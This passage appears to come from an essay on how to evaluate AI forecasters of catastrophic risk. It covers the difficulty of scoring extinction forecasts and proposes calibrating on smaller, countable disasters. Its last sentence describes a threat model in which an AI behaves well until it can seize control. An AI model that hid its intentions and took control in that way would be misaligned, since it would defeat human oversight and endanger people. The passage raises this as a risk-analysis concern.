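There is still no way to score these forecasters on extinction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. The agreement is impressive, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and he will have to wait 14 years to find out. Harford points out that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction.

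He sees more promise in smaller disasters, because people can count them. AIRO forecasts many of these, including harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the models can answer hundreds of such questions without fatigue. If they turned out to be well calibrated on the smaller losses, their estimates for larger ones would deserve more trust. How much more depends on how an extinction would come about. If software errors and cyberattacks grew steadily worse, forecasters could learn from the smaller accidents that came first. But an AI system that behaved well until it was able to seize control would cause no such accidents beforehand, so even a forecaster with a perfect record on accidents could miss it.
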